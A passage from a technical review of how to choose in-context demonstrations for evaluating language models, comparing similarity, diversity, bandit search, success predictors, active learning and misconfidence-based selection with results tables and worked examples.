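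The paper concludes that diversity helps on harder tasks. The GeoQuery results support this, since the combined rule beat similarity by about 11 points on the harder questions and about 4 on the easier ones. But on mathematics and reading, this model did at least as well with random demonstrations as with the combined rule, so the combined rule's gains over similarity on those tasks are evidence against choosing by similarity rather than evidence for diversity.

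With many demonstrations, the choice of rule matters even less. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets, for 54 comparisons per rule. Choosing by similarity was significantly better than random choice in 5 of them, and choosing for diversity was in 7. This is probably because 64 demonstrations already covered over 80% of the range of most datasets, regardless of the rule. Similarity did help when there were only a few demonstrations. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) also found that retrieval's lead shrinks as demonstrations are added.

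### CASE: searching for a good set

Similarity and diversity are guesses about what will help. An evaluator can also test sets of demonstrations on a validation set and keep the best, but a pool of 1,000 examples contains more than eight trillion sets of five, too many to test. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces many slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which to try next. In its method, CASE, each set of demonstrations is a machine, and its payout is the model's accuracy on 20 validation questions.

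CASE saves trials by predicting the accuracy of sets it has not tried:

predicted accuracy of S = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

Here sᵢ is example i's average similarity to the validation questions, and wᵢ is a weight that CASE estimates from the trials so far. Because sets share examples, each trial gives information about many other sets. The search runs like this:

1. Sort the pool into five clusters. Each candidate set has one example from each cluster.
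2. Start with ten random sets as the provisional best, and keep a shortlist of five challengers.
3. In each round, draw some new sets at random and keep the five with the highest predictions as challengers. If the best challenger has a higher prediction than the weakest of the ten, swap them.
4. Try the set whose result would best settle the closest contest between a leading set and a challenger. Update the weights.
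5. Stop when no challenger could plausibly be much better than the ten leading sets.

A single trial of 20 questions is a noisy measurement, with a standard error of about 9 points if the true accuracy is 80%. Pooling results across trials reduces this noise. But the formula has no term for interactions between examples, so it cannot predict that two useful examples will be redundant together.

Purohit and colleagues ran the search on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and then used the chosen sets with GPT-3.5. These are GPT-3.5's scores with five demonstrations, in percent:

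| Task | Random | Nearest neighbours | Hand-picked | Each set tried once | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.8 | 53.1 | 73.5 | 76.7 | 79.9 |
| AquaRat (algebra) | 49.8 | 52.8 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 54.7 |
| TabMWP (sums about tables) | 55.9 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 81.2 | 83.4 |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 53.7 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 54.1 | 59.7 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 81.0 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 84.5 |

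CASE beat random choice on all five tasks. The fifth column shows a simpler search that tries each candidate set once and keeps the best. This search achieved most of CASE's gain on GSM8K and TabMWP but almost none on the other three tasks, where the differences between sets were probably too small for one noisy trial to detect.

CASE's search on GSM8K took 480 model calls, or 24 trials if each used all 20 questions. EXPLORA, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, took 3,619 calls and scored 77.9%. On AquaRat, however, CASE needed slightly more calls than EXPLORA.

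A hybrid version keeps the ten best sets and picks the one most similar to each test question. It reached 87.5% on GSM8K, but it also took a majority vote over several answers from the model. Voting alone raised nearest-neighbour retrieval from 53.1% to 80.2%, so selection may have contributed little to the hybrid's gain. Such a large jump also suggests many of GPT-3.5's single answers were unstable, which makes the GSM8K comparisons less trustworthy. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. On GPT-4o-mini, CASE scored 91.1%, but Purohit and colleagues give no figure for random choice on that model.

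### DiSP: predicting whether a set will work

Random sets of demonstrations are easy to draw, and for many questions a large share of them lead to a correct answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, therefore draw random sets until a small classifier predicts that one will do so. They call this classifier a judge, although it assesses the prompt and not the answer. Their method, DiSP, has a training stage and a test stage.

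For each training question, DiSP draws many random sets of demonstrations, each with one demonstration per label, and runs the model on the question with each set. It then sorts the questions into four difficulty levels by the share of correct answers, and trains a router to predict a question's level from its text. For each level except the hardest, it also trains a success predictor, which estimates the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly with a given set.

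At test time, the router assigns the question to a difficulty level. DiSP then draws random sets of demonstrations until the success predictor accepts one or the level's limit is reached, and runs the model only after that. If the question is in the hardest level or the predictor accepts no set, DiSP uses a random set and attaches a warning.

If a question's success rate is ρ, the chance that at least one of K random sets works is 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. With a success rate of 20% and ten sets, the chance is 89%. The success predictor still has to identify a set that works.

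Wang and colleagues tested DiSP on five classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent and, where they report it, the total time for training and testing per dataset:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 66.4 | 69.8 | – |
| Random | 73.3 | 77.8 | – |
| Retrieval by shared words (BM25) | 74.8 | 80.5 | – |
| UPRISE | 73.6 | 80.3 | 13.8 |
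| Se² | 72.1 | 80.1 | 115.4 |
| SeDPO | 71.5 | 78.4 | 157.6 |
| DiSP | 77.6 | 82.9 | 6.8 |

UPRISE, Se² and SeDPO are earlier methods that learn to select demonstrations. On both models, all three did worse than BM25, a decades-old search formula, and on Llama two of them did worse than random choice.

The difficulty levels also show how much any selection rule could gain. Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 random sets of demonstrations on each test question. On SST-2, Llama 3 8B answered 94.0% of the questions correctly with nearly every set and 5.3% with very few sets, which left 0.7% in between. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, 28.1% were in between. DiSP's gain over random choice was accordingly smaller on SST-2, at 0.5 points, than on TREC, at 5.4 points. The model could still answer some of the hardest questions correctly with rarer sets, but a random search would seldom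 find those sets.

### When elaborate rules lose

A much simpler learned method does well on some models and badly on others. Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, study intent classification, where the model works out what a customer wants from a short message. The method trains a logistic regression (a basic statistical classifier) to predict whether two messages have the same label, using only the similarity of their words and the ratio of their lengths. It then gives the model the five examples most likely to share the test message's label.

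On BANKING77, which has 77 labels, Meta-Sel raised Llama 2 7B's score from 2.1% with random demonstrations to 81.1%. Five random demonstrations can show at most five of the labels, so much of the gain probably came from simply showing the model the right label. Choosing by word similarity alone worked nearly as well as the full method, with Qwen3-8B scoring 91.9% and 92.3% respectively. But on CLINC150, which has 150 labels, the stronger GPT-OSS-20B scored 84.6% with Meta-Sel and 91.6% with random demonstrations. Wang and Jia suggest that similar messages with different labels, such as requests to set a reminder and to set a timer, confused a model that already knew the task.

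Elaborate rules for choosing demonstrations can be slow and sometimes do worse than random choice. In *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for In-Context Learning*, an AAAI conference paper, Shu and Du (2025) tested six algorithms on Llama 3 8B with 4, 8, 10 and 20 demonstrations. Either UPRISE or CBDS, which selects by hidden concepts, came first in 14 of 20 comparisons, but they took about 3 and 5 seconds per question, respectively, to choose demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, CBDS scored below random choice on SST-2 (73.2% against 91.7%) and on MRPC, a paraphrase task (57.3% against 62.3%).

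RD-direct, which did worse than random choice most consistently, scored about 34% to 41% on MRPC, where random choice scored about 59% to 63%. But RD-direct, which comes from the work of Min and colleagues described above, is a way of presenting demonstrations to the model, so its low scores are weak evidence about selection. The random baseline also seems too low. Random demonstrations gave only 27% to 29% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, while Xiao and colleagues got 71% from the closely related Llama 3.1 8B with four random demonstrations. Shu and Du's prompts or scoring probably lowered the model's results, and some of the algorithms may have gained by compensating for that.

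### What the score measures

With one fixed set, every test question follows the same demonstrations, so the score describes the model with that prompt. This holds whether the set is random, diverse or the best from a CASE search, although the CASE set is tuned on validation labels. A fixed set also takes less computation, because the computer can process the demonstrations once and reuse the result for every question. However, a lucky or unlucky choice of set affects the whole test.

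Retrieval removes the random draw, since the same question always gets the same demonstrations. The score then depends on the pool and the encoder, as KATE's results on TriviaQA showed, so it describes the model and the retriever together. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reported that Medprompt, a system that uses GPT-4, scored 90.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Medprompt retrieved 20 demonstrations for each question, added reasoning that GPT-4 had written, and took a vote over 11 runs with the answer options shuffled, so the score describes the whole system rather than GPT-4 alone.

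In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025), the same system, Medprompt, lowered GPT-4o's score on listing possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%. Retrieval was only one of the changes to the prompt, so it may not have caused the drop. Across the study's clinical tasks, however, retrieved demonstrations did not consistently beat random ones.

Retrieval can also put the answer to a test question in the prompt. One test question in Natural Questions asks which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence, are modelled on. KATE retrieved almost the same question from the pool, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 then answered correctly, whereas with random demonstrations it named the Shalimar gardens. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*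 (2020) found that between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions its annotators checked had a duplicate in the training set, which is where KATE gets its demonstrations. Random choice from a pool of 79,000 questions would almost never pick a test question's duplicate, whereas retrieval is designed to pick the most similar questions.

Only part of KATE's gain comes from such overlap. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-3 describe tables in words, and scored the descriptions by how closely they matched a reference (BLEU, from 0 to 100). Retrieval raised the score from 31.2 to 47.8 for tables that shared many column headings with the pool, and from 25.6 to 32.9, a smaller but still substantial gain, for tables that shared none.

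An evaluator can check for this problem by removing near-duplicates from the pool or by measuring how well the retriever does without the model. Liu and colleagues did the second. On Natural Questions, copying the answer to the nearest question scored 24.0%, not far below GPT-3's 28.6% with random demonstrations. On IMDB, with an encoder trained on film reviews, a majority vote among the retrieved labels scored 92.5%, and adding GPT-3 raised this only to 93.4%.

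## Does active learning carry over to choosing demonstrations?

Active learning carries over only partly to choosing demonstrations. It is a family of methods for deciding which examples are worth paying people to label. Its best-known rule is to label the examples on which the model's predictions are least certain. Used alone to choose demonstrations, this rule does about as well as random choice, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. It does better when combined with a rule that spreads the labels across the pool. Nearly all the evidence comes from models from 2023 or earlier.

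The selection rules in the previous section mostly assume that the pool already has labels. Retrieval, for example, needs a label on every example it might pick. An evaluator with a thousand unlabelled chatbot replies and time to label 20 must first decide which 20 to label, which is the problem active learning addresses.

### The loop and its formulas

Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the usual set-up, pool-based active learning, as a loop:

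1. Train a model on a small labelled set.
2. Use the model to score every unlabelled item in the pool by how informative its label would be.
3. Ask a person to label the item or items with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the labelled set, retrain the model and return to step 2.

The simplest score is the model's uncertainty, and choosing examples by it is called uncertainty sampling. Settles generated 400 points from two groups and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. Its accuracy was 70% with 30 labeled points chosen at random and 90% with 30 chosen by uncertainty sampling. Most of the random points were far from the boundary between the groups, so they did little to locate it. On a real task, separating baseball posts from hockey posts, a classifier trained on 30 labeled posts reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random choice.

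*Active Learning* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, gives three common ways to measure uncertainty. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model assigns to label y for item x, and let y₁ and y₂ be the most and second most probable labels.

- Least confidence picks the x with the highest 1 − P(y₁ | x).
- Margin picks the x with the lowest P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x).
- Entropy picks the x with the highest −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), summed over all the labels.

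With two labels, least confidence, margin and entropy all produce the same ranking, because each depends only on how close the probabilities are to 0.5. With three or more labels, the rankings can differ. Suppose the refusal task had a third label for partial refusals, and the model gave the labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one reply and 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 for another. Margin would select the first reply, because its top two labels are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy would select the second.

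For the pool of six replies, the zero-shot probabilities give these values (entropy is in bits, so its maximum with two labels is 1):

| Item | Probability of R | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hot-wiring) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| B (pancakes) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| C (limerick) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| D (parking fine) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
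| E (lock) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| F (share price) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

An evaluator who can label only two items would therefore choose C and F, which tie for first place, but the model already classifies both correctly. Its worst mistake is E, yet by these measures it is almost as certain about E as about the pancake recipe. Uncertainty sampling has to work without gold labels, so it cannot find items on which the model is confidently wrong. The next section covers misconfidence, a measure that uses the gold label to find such items.

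### What changes when the weights stay fixed

Active learning was designed for models that learn by training, but an evaluator can also use it to choose demonstrations over several rounds. New demonstrations change the model's probabilities even though its weights stay the same, so the evaluator can put the first few labelled examples in the prompt, score the pool again and choose more. At least one method described below does this. Without retraining, step 4 of the loop seems to disappear, and Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, argue a little too strongly that several rounds therefore make no sense. They stop after one.

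The small number of examples is a bigger difference. A classifier may train on hundreds of labelled items, among which one odd item does little harm. In a prompt with five demonstrations, one odd item is a fifth of the evidence. Settles reports that uncertainty sampling tends to pick outliers, since an item can lie right on the boundary and still resemble nothing else in the pool. One remedy in the survey is to weight uncertainty by how typical the item is:

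value of x = uncertainty(x) × (average similarity of x to the pool)^β

Here β sets how much typicality counts.

Demonstrations also show the model what typical inputs look like, one of the four things Min and colleagues separated. If C and F were the only demonstrations, the prompt would contain a counter-offer and a reluctant guess, with no plain refusal and no plain answer. The model might then treat borderline replies as typical. A classifier trained on an unrepresentative set can have a similar problem, but it usually has many more examples to correct it.

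### The 2023 test on GPT and OPT models

Margatina and colleagues ran the broadest early test of active learning for demonstrations. They used 15 open models with between about 125 million and 30 billion parameters, eight from the GPT family and seven from OPT, a family released by Meta. The tasks were 15 classification datasets and 9 multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, which they chose in one of four ways:

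- at random
- by diversity, taking one example from each of 16 clusters
- by similarity to the test question, using KATE's nearest-neighbour method
- by uncertainty, taking the examples with the highest perplexity

Similarity came first overall, with its largest lead in classification. With similar demonstrations, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had a higher average classification score than GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) with random ones. Diversity was almost always second. On the multiple-choice tasks, the three methods other than similarity scored close to one another.

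Similarity had an advantage, though, because it picks a different 16 examples for every test question. It may therefore need labels for much of the pool, while the other methods need 16 labels in total. Margatina and colleagues call this labelling requirement a crucial limitation. For an evaluator who can label only a few examples, the relevant comparison is among the other three methods, of which diversity did best.

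The paper gives conflicting accounts of how uncertainty compared with random choice. Its introduction puts uncertainty slightly ahead, but its results section ranks uncertainty last of the four methods. The ranking also depended on the metric. For the three models examined most closely, similarity ranked first by F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) and diversity ranked first by accuracy. The only safe conclusion is that uncertainty did poorly for a method that is among the strongest in ordinary active learning.

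There is a more basic problem with this result, which is that perplexity is a poor measure of uncertainty about a label. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it))

Perplexity measures how surprising the wording of the input is to the model, regardless of the label. If someone asks about an obscure solvent in misspelled English and the chatbot answers "I can't help with that", the text will have a high perplexity even though its label is obvious. The reply about the limerick uses ordinary words, but the model is nearly undecided about its label. Choosing by perplexity therefore favours strange texts, which are the outliers that Settles warned about.

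Margatina and colleagues used perplexity because, they say, a language model without a trained classification layer does not provide a probability for each class. But an evaluator can compare the model's probabilities for the label words, such as R and N, as other researchers did with similar models in the same year. The perplexity experiment is good evidence against choosing demonstrations with surprising wording, but much weaker evidence against choosing those with uncertain labels.

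Other work on perplexity agrees with them. *ALLabel* (2025), a newer active-learning method for finding named entities in text, cites Gonen and colleagues' finding that examples with low perplexity often work better.

In a follow-up experiment on the GPT models, Margatina and colleagues compared the most uncertain demonstrations with the least uncertain ones. The smaller models did better with the least uncertain demonstrations, while the larger ones, most clearly GPT-NeoX, began to benefit from the most uncertain ones. The researchers expected still larger models to follow the same pattern. This was a reasonable guess, but it rested mainly on one model, and the ranking of the four methods did not change when they grouped all the models by size.

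### Adding coverage: vote-k and AdaICL

Researchers have had more success by combining uncertainty with coverage, so that the labelled examples represent most of the pool. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, split the problem into two steps. The evaluator first chooses a small set of examples to label, and then, for each test question, retrieves the most similar examples from that set. Their method for the first step, vote-k, works like this for a budget of 100 labels:

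1. Convert every unlabelled item to a vector and link it to its 150 nearest neighbours.
2. Score each item u by the votes of the items that have u among their neighbours. An item's vote is worth 1 if none of its neighbours is in the chosen set yet, 0.1 if one is, 0.01 if two are, and so on.
3. Choose the item with the highest score, update the votes and repeat until there are ten items. Have people label them.
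4. Use these ten as demonstrations, and record the model's confidence on every other item in the pool.
5. Sort the remaining items by confidence into 100 equal groups. Discard the ten most confident groups and take the item with the highest score from each of the other 90.

In symbols, the score in step 2 is

score(u) = Σ ρ^(−c(v)), summed over the unlabelled items v that have u as a neighbour

where c(v) is the number of v's neighbours already chosen and ρ = 10. The shrinking votes push the method toward parts of the pool that it has not covered. Vote-k uses the model's confidence too, but mostly to get a mixture of easy and hard items.

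Su and colleagues tested vote-k on ten datasets, mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It beat random choice by an average of 5.2 points with 100 labels and 5.8 points with 18. On six of the ten datasets, 18 labels chosen by vote-k were better than 100 random ones. They also compared it with several other methods on three tasks, with 100 labels each:

| Method | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Film reviews, five labels (SST-5) | Dialogue (MWoZ) |
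|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.2 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Least confidence | 68.4 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Diversity | 68.2 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| Vote-k without confidence | 69.5 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| Vote-k | 70.7 | 53.0 | 51.4 |

In Su and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty sampling beat random choice on all three tasks, by 2 to 3 points. Unlike Margatina and colleagues, they measured the model's confidence in its answer. They also retrieved demonstrations from the 100 labelled examples, so an outlier would seldom end up in a prompt. Still, most of vote-k's gain comes from coverage, since the version that ignores the model's confidence scores only about 1 point below the full one. That version also runs more than ten times as fast.

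The retrieval step matters a great deal. When Su and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the 100 labelled examples, vote-k lost its advantage over random labelling on HellaSwag (62.5 against 63.2) and did much worse than random labelling on MWoZ (35.6 against 43.8). A few examples drawn at random from a well-spread set may not be well spread themselves. Vote-k still helped without retrieval when the budget was 18, possibly because every labelled example fitted into the prompt.

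*Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?* (Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) gives uncertainty a larger role. Its method, AdaICL, first finds the hard examples, the half of the pool where the model is least confident in its predicted label. Each hard example covers the hard examples near it, and AdaICL repeatedly picks for labelling the one that covers the most examples not yet covered. If it covers them all before the labelling budget runs out, it adds the newly labelled examples to the set it retrieves demonstrations from, scores the pool again and continues. This restores much of the active learning loop, but changes the prompt instead of retraining the model.

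Mavromatis and colleagues labelled 20 examples with each method, in most cases after starting from ten labelled ones, and retrieved five demonstrations for each test question. Averaging their results over seven classification tasks gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Method | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| Most uncertain | 62.7 | 59.0 |
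| Vote-k | 63.8 | 60.2 |
| AdaICL | 67.1 | 63.8 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty alone was no better than choosing at random, but AdaICL beat random choice by 3 to 5 points. GPT-J's poor result with the most uncertain examples comes entirely from TREC, a question-classification task, where it scored 35.9% against 49.3% with random examples. On the other six tasks, the most uncertain examples beat random ones by half a point on average. The 20 most uncertain TREC questions may have been too similar, or may have left out some labels, but Mavromatis and colleagues do not investigate this.

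Vote-k did slightly worse than random choice on GPT-J in this study, although it did much better than random choice in the paper that introduced it. The two studies used different budgets, prompts and datasets, and results for a single task often varied by several points between repeated runs. Both studies support combining uncertainty with coverage, but the size of the gain is unlikely to carry over to another task or a newer model. Su and colleagues found that the gain on HellaSwag shrank with model size, from 7.5 points on GPT-Neo to 2.6 on GPT-3.

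The choice of hard or easy examples can also affect the model's confidence. Mavromatis and colleagues compared AdaICL with a version that labels easy examples close to the hard ones. The easy examples tended to make GPT-Neo overconfident. With hard examples, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy fell from 0.2–0.3 to about 0.1 in two cases they examined. This matters for evaluations that score a model's confidence as well as its answers.

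### Rules that look for low uncertainty

Some methods use uncertainty in almost the opposite way. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a group of them that look for the demonstration d that leaves the model least uncertain about the test question x:

choose the d with the lowest H(ŷ | d, x)

H is the entropy of the model's answer. Uncertainty sampling picks the pool item whose answer the model is least sure of, whereas this rule picks the demonstration that makes the model surest of its answer to the test question. The two methods can pick very different examples, so evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

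The second rule takes a lot of compute, because the model has to run once for every pair of candidate and test question. With 1,000 candidates and 500 questions, that is 500,000 runs. The rule also scores each demonstration separately, so it may choose several that are redundant. The model can also be confident in a wrong answer, as with item E.

### Looking inside the model

A model's output probabilities only crudely summarize what happens inside it, so its internal activity might better predict which demonstrations will help. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) tested this idea in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* and found little support for it.

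They took about 1,000 candidate demonstrations for each of four tasks: two sets of multiple-choice science questions, a set of yes-or-no questions and GSM8K. They placed each candidate by itself before every test question and measured the model's accuracy. They also recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and summarized them with statistics such as the mean size, variance and largest value. If activations were a good way to choose demonstrations, candidates with high values (or low ones) would have given better accuracy.

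Most of the tests used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Across all the models, tasks and statistics, the rank correlation with accuracy stayed between -0.33 and 0.33 and was often close to zero. On one set of science questions, none of the statistics identified the best demonstration. Some single demonstrations lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level.

Many of the correlations had p-values below 0.001, which Osman and colleagues misread as strong evidence that there was no correlation. A low p-value is evidence of a correlation, because it means that one that large would be very unlikely if the true correlation were zero. With 1,000 candidates, even a correlation of 0.1 has a p-value of about 0.0015, so some of these statistics probably do have a real but weak relationship with accuracy. The results with high p-values are the ones compatible with no relationship.

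Their practical advice still holds after this correction. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the candidates' ranks, and it was the highest of many they tried. The method would also require running the model on every pair of candidate and test question. They recommend using the model's uncertainty or its attention weights instead, but did not test either. Their results cover one-demonstration prompts on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and more sophisticated ways of reading activations might do better.

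### Human labels where the model's labels fit together worst

The most encouraging recent result comes from a different kind of task, predicting how most people in a given country answered a survey question. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, gave Llama-3.1-70B this task with other survey questions as demonstrations. A search chose the answers to those questions so that each could be predicted from the others. A later section covers how well such self-supplied labels work.

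The labels worked worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each of these countries, Mahbub and colleagues added four human answers, one in each of four splits of the data. They fixed the human answer in place and ran the search again, so that all the other labels could change to fit it. They compared three ways of choosing which question to give a human answer to. The table shows the accuracy on test questions, in percent:

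| Question chosen for a human answer | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label least predictable from the other labels | 76 | 61 | 70 |
| Lowest confidence in the model's prediction | 72 | 54 | 37 |
| Random | 61 | 54 | 42 |

Human answers to the least predictable questions helped more than answers to random ones in all three countries. The method in the middle row, which is closer to ordinary uncertainty sampling, did better than random choice in Britain, equally well in Indonesia and worse in Nigeria. The experiment therefore supports Mahbub and colleagues' measure of uncertainty more than uncertainty sampling in general.

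The result differs from the 2023 one partly because uncertainty is measured from the labels. A question scores as uncertain when its label fits badly with the others, however ordinary its wording. Another difference is that a human answer here could change the labels on many other demonstrations, much as a new label in ordinary active learning changes a classifier's predictions across the whole pool. In the experiment by Margatina and colleagues, an uncertain example was only one of 16 demonstrations. In Nigeria, 77% of the labels were correct without human help and 92% with it, and one human answer per split could directly account for only a small part of that increase. The model was also more than twice as large as any that Margatina and colleagues used.

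The evidence is still limited. Mahbub and colleagues used a single random seed and found no significant change for the other ten countries in the dataset. The search also seems noisy. When they chose Nigerian questions by the model's confidence in its predictions, only 61% of the labels were correct, compared with 77% when they used no human answers. Adding correct answers should not lower accuracy that much, so some of the 28-point lead over random choice in Nigeria may be luck. Repeating the search with several seeds would show how much.

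## Do hard or misclassified examples make good demonstrations?

Uncertainty sampling misses item E, the model's worst mistake in the pool of six replies. An evaluator whose pool has gold labels can find such mistakes and use them as demonstrations. A few can improve a prompt, especially if the test contains similar cases, but filling the prompt with them seems to remove most of the benefit. Someone needs to check their labels first, because a gold label is much more likely than usual to be wrong when the model disagrees with it.

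### Misclassified, uncertain and hard for any solver

Researchers call an example hard for different reasons. The model may misclassify it, or may be uncertain about it without necessarily being wrong. Or the example may be hard in general, so that other models and careful people also get it wrong or disagree about it.

In the pool of six, the model misclassifies D and E and is uncertain about C, D and F. Its probabilities can't show which items are hard for solvers in general, because that requires answers from other solvers. People might well disagree about C, where the chatbot offers a kind limerick instead of a cruel one. Most people would probably see at once that the history of locks in E doesn't explain how to pick one, so the error on E looks like a weakness of this particular model. An example that is hard for solvers in general is a risky demonstration because its gold label may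 be arbitrary or wrong.

### Why mistakes might help

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, make the basic argument for using examples the model gets wrong. A demonstration gives the model more information when its label contradicts the model's prediction. If the model would have given that label anyway, adding the demonstration to the prompt should barely change its predictions.

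The refusal task shows how this could work. Items A and B fit both the rule the evaluator wants, which is whether the chatbot delivered what the user asked for, and a simpler rule, which is whether the reply sounds like a refusal. D and E fit only the first rule, so the model can use them to infer which rule to follow. C is useful for the same reason even though the model already classifies it correctly, so an example doesn't have to be misclassified to be informative.

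*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested informativeness directly on two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion parameters. The demonstrations came either from ten examples that several rules could explain or from ten that only one rule could explain. The single-rule examples gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and their advantage generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight.

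The argument for using misclassified examples covers only the input-label mapping, though. Easy demonstrations can still show the model the format, the label space and what typical inputs look like. And when demonstrations include reasoning, the model has to be able to follow it. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that worked solutions in a model's own style helped it more than the dataset's solutions, although the difference was smaller for stronger models. This finding is about how a solution is written, not how hard the problem is, so an evaluator could still pair a hard problem with a solution that is easy to follow.

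### In-Context Reflection

Xu and Zhang's method, In-Context Reflection (ICR), ranks examples by misconfidence. For an input x with gold label y, this is

misconfidence(x, y) = max P(y′ | x) / P(y | x), with the maximum taken over all wrong labels y′

The value is above 1 when the model prefers a wrong label and below 1 when it prefers the gold label. For the pool of six, the zero-shot probabilities give these values:

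| Item | Gold label | Probability of the gold label | Probability of the wrong label | Misconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hot-wiring) | R | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B (pancakes) | N | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C (limerick) | R | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| D (parking fine) | N | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| E (lock) | R | 0.08 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| F (share price) | N | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

An evaluator choosing two items would take E and D, whereas uncertainty sampling chose C and F. The full method works like this:

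1. Draw 16 demonstrations at random from the labelled pool.
2. With these in the prompt, run the model on every other example in the pool and calculate its misconfidence.
3. Replace eight of the 16 demonstrations with the eight examples that have the highest misconfidence.
4. Use the resulting prompt for every test question, or return to step 2 for another round.

Xu and Zhang tested one round of this on GPT-3.5 with 13 classification tasks, many of them about hate speech. ICR chose from 500 labelled examples per task. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is for a version that picks all 16 demonstrations by misconfidence. Its figures were calculated by subtracting the accuracy losses Xu and Zhang report for that version.

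| Tasks | Random | Best of ten random sets | Nearest neighbours (KATE) | ICR | All 16 by misconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (4 tasks) | 76.6 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Ethos (4 tasks) | 70.7 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 82.2 | 71.8 |
| TweetEval (3 tasks) | 64.5 | 69.8 | 68.1 | 71.6 | 66.5 |
| HateSpeech18 | 74.2 | 82.6 | 78.2 | 87.0 | 75.0 |
| Poem Sentiment | 70.2 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 70.2 |
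| Average | 71.2 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 80.0 | 72.7 |

ICR beat random choice by about 9 points on average. Xu and Zhang report a 4 percent gain over the strongest alternative, a retrieval method that scored 76.0%. But outside GLUE, choosing all 16 demonstrations by misconfidence was hardly better than choosing them at random, so the random half of the prompt seems essential.

Their explanation is that the top-ranked examples misrepresent how common each label is. GLUE's labels are well balanced, so it is affected least. On MRPC, the paraphrase task in GLUE, most of the model's confident mistakes were on sentence pairs with the same meaning. ICR added such pairs to the prompt, and accuracy on pairs of this kind rose.

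This suggests that ICR works partly by correcting a bias toward one answer. ICR prompts built for one GLUE task also did about as well on other GLUE tasks as random demonstrations from those tasks. This fits the explanation, because all four tasks have yes-or-no answers. If so, adding eight random examples of the neglected label might achieve much of the same gain, but none of the compared methods does this.

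The results of some further tests are less favourable to ICR:

- When they calculated misconfidence from a zero-shot prompt, as in the table for the six replies, accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. Many zero-shot mistakes may come from misunderstanding the task, which any demonstrations would correct.
- Five rounds of replacement did not steadily improve on one. Xu and Zhang suspect that replacing half the prompt at a time is too large a step.
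- On the two tasks where they compared prompts with different average misconfidence, higher was generally better. But examples that the model got confidently right made better demonstrations than borderline ones, which is a further reason to doubt uncertainty sampling.

The average gain probably overstates what an evaluator should expect. Xu and Zhang left out several tasks on which random demonstrations already scored above 90%, and the four Ethos test sets had only 87 items each. They also used a single model, which is now old.

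### MarginSel

Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *MarginSel*, define hard examples by the model's hesitation instead of its errors. Their method has two steps:

1. Without demonstrations, the model lists every label that might apply to each example in the pool, and does the same for the test question. The instructions tell it to include a label when in doubt.
2. The method picks examples for which the model listed exactly the same labels as for the test question. If there are too many, it samples from them, favouring those with rare gold labels.

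A setting called α fixes the share of demonstrations that come from step 2, and nearest-neighbour retrieval supplies the rest.

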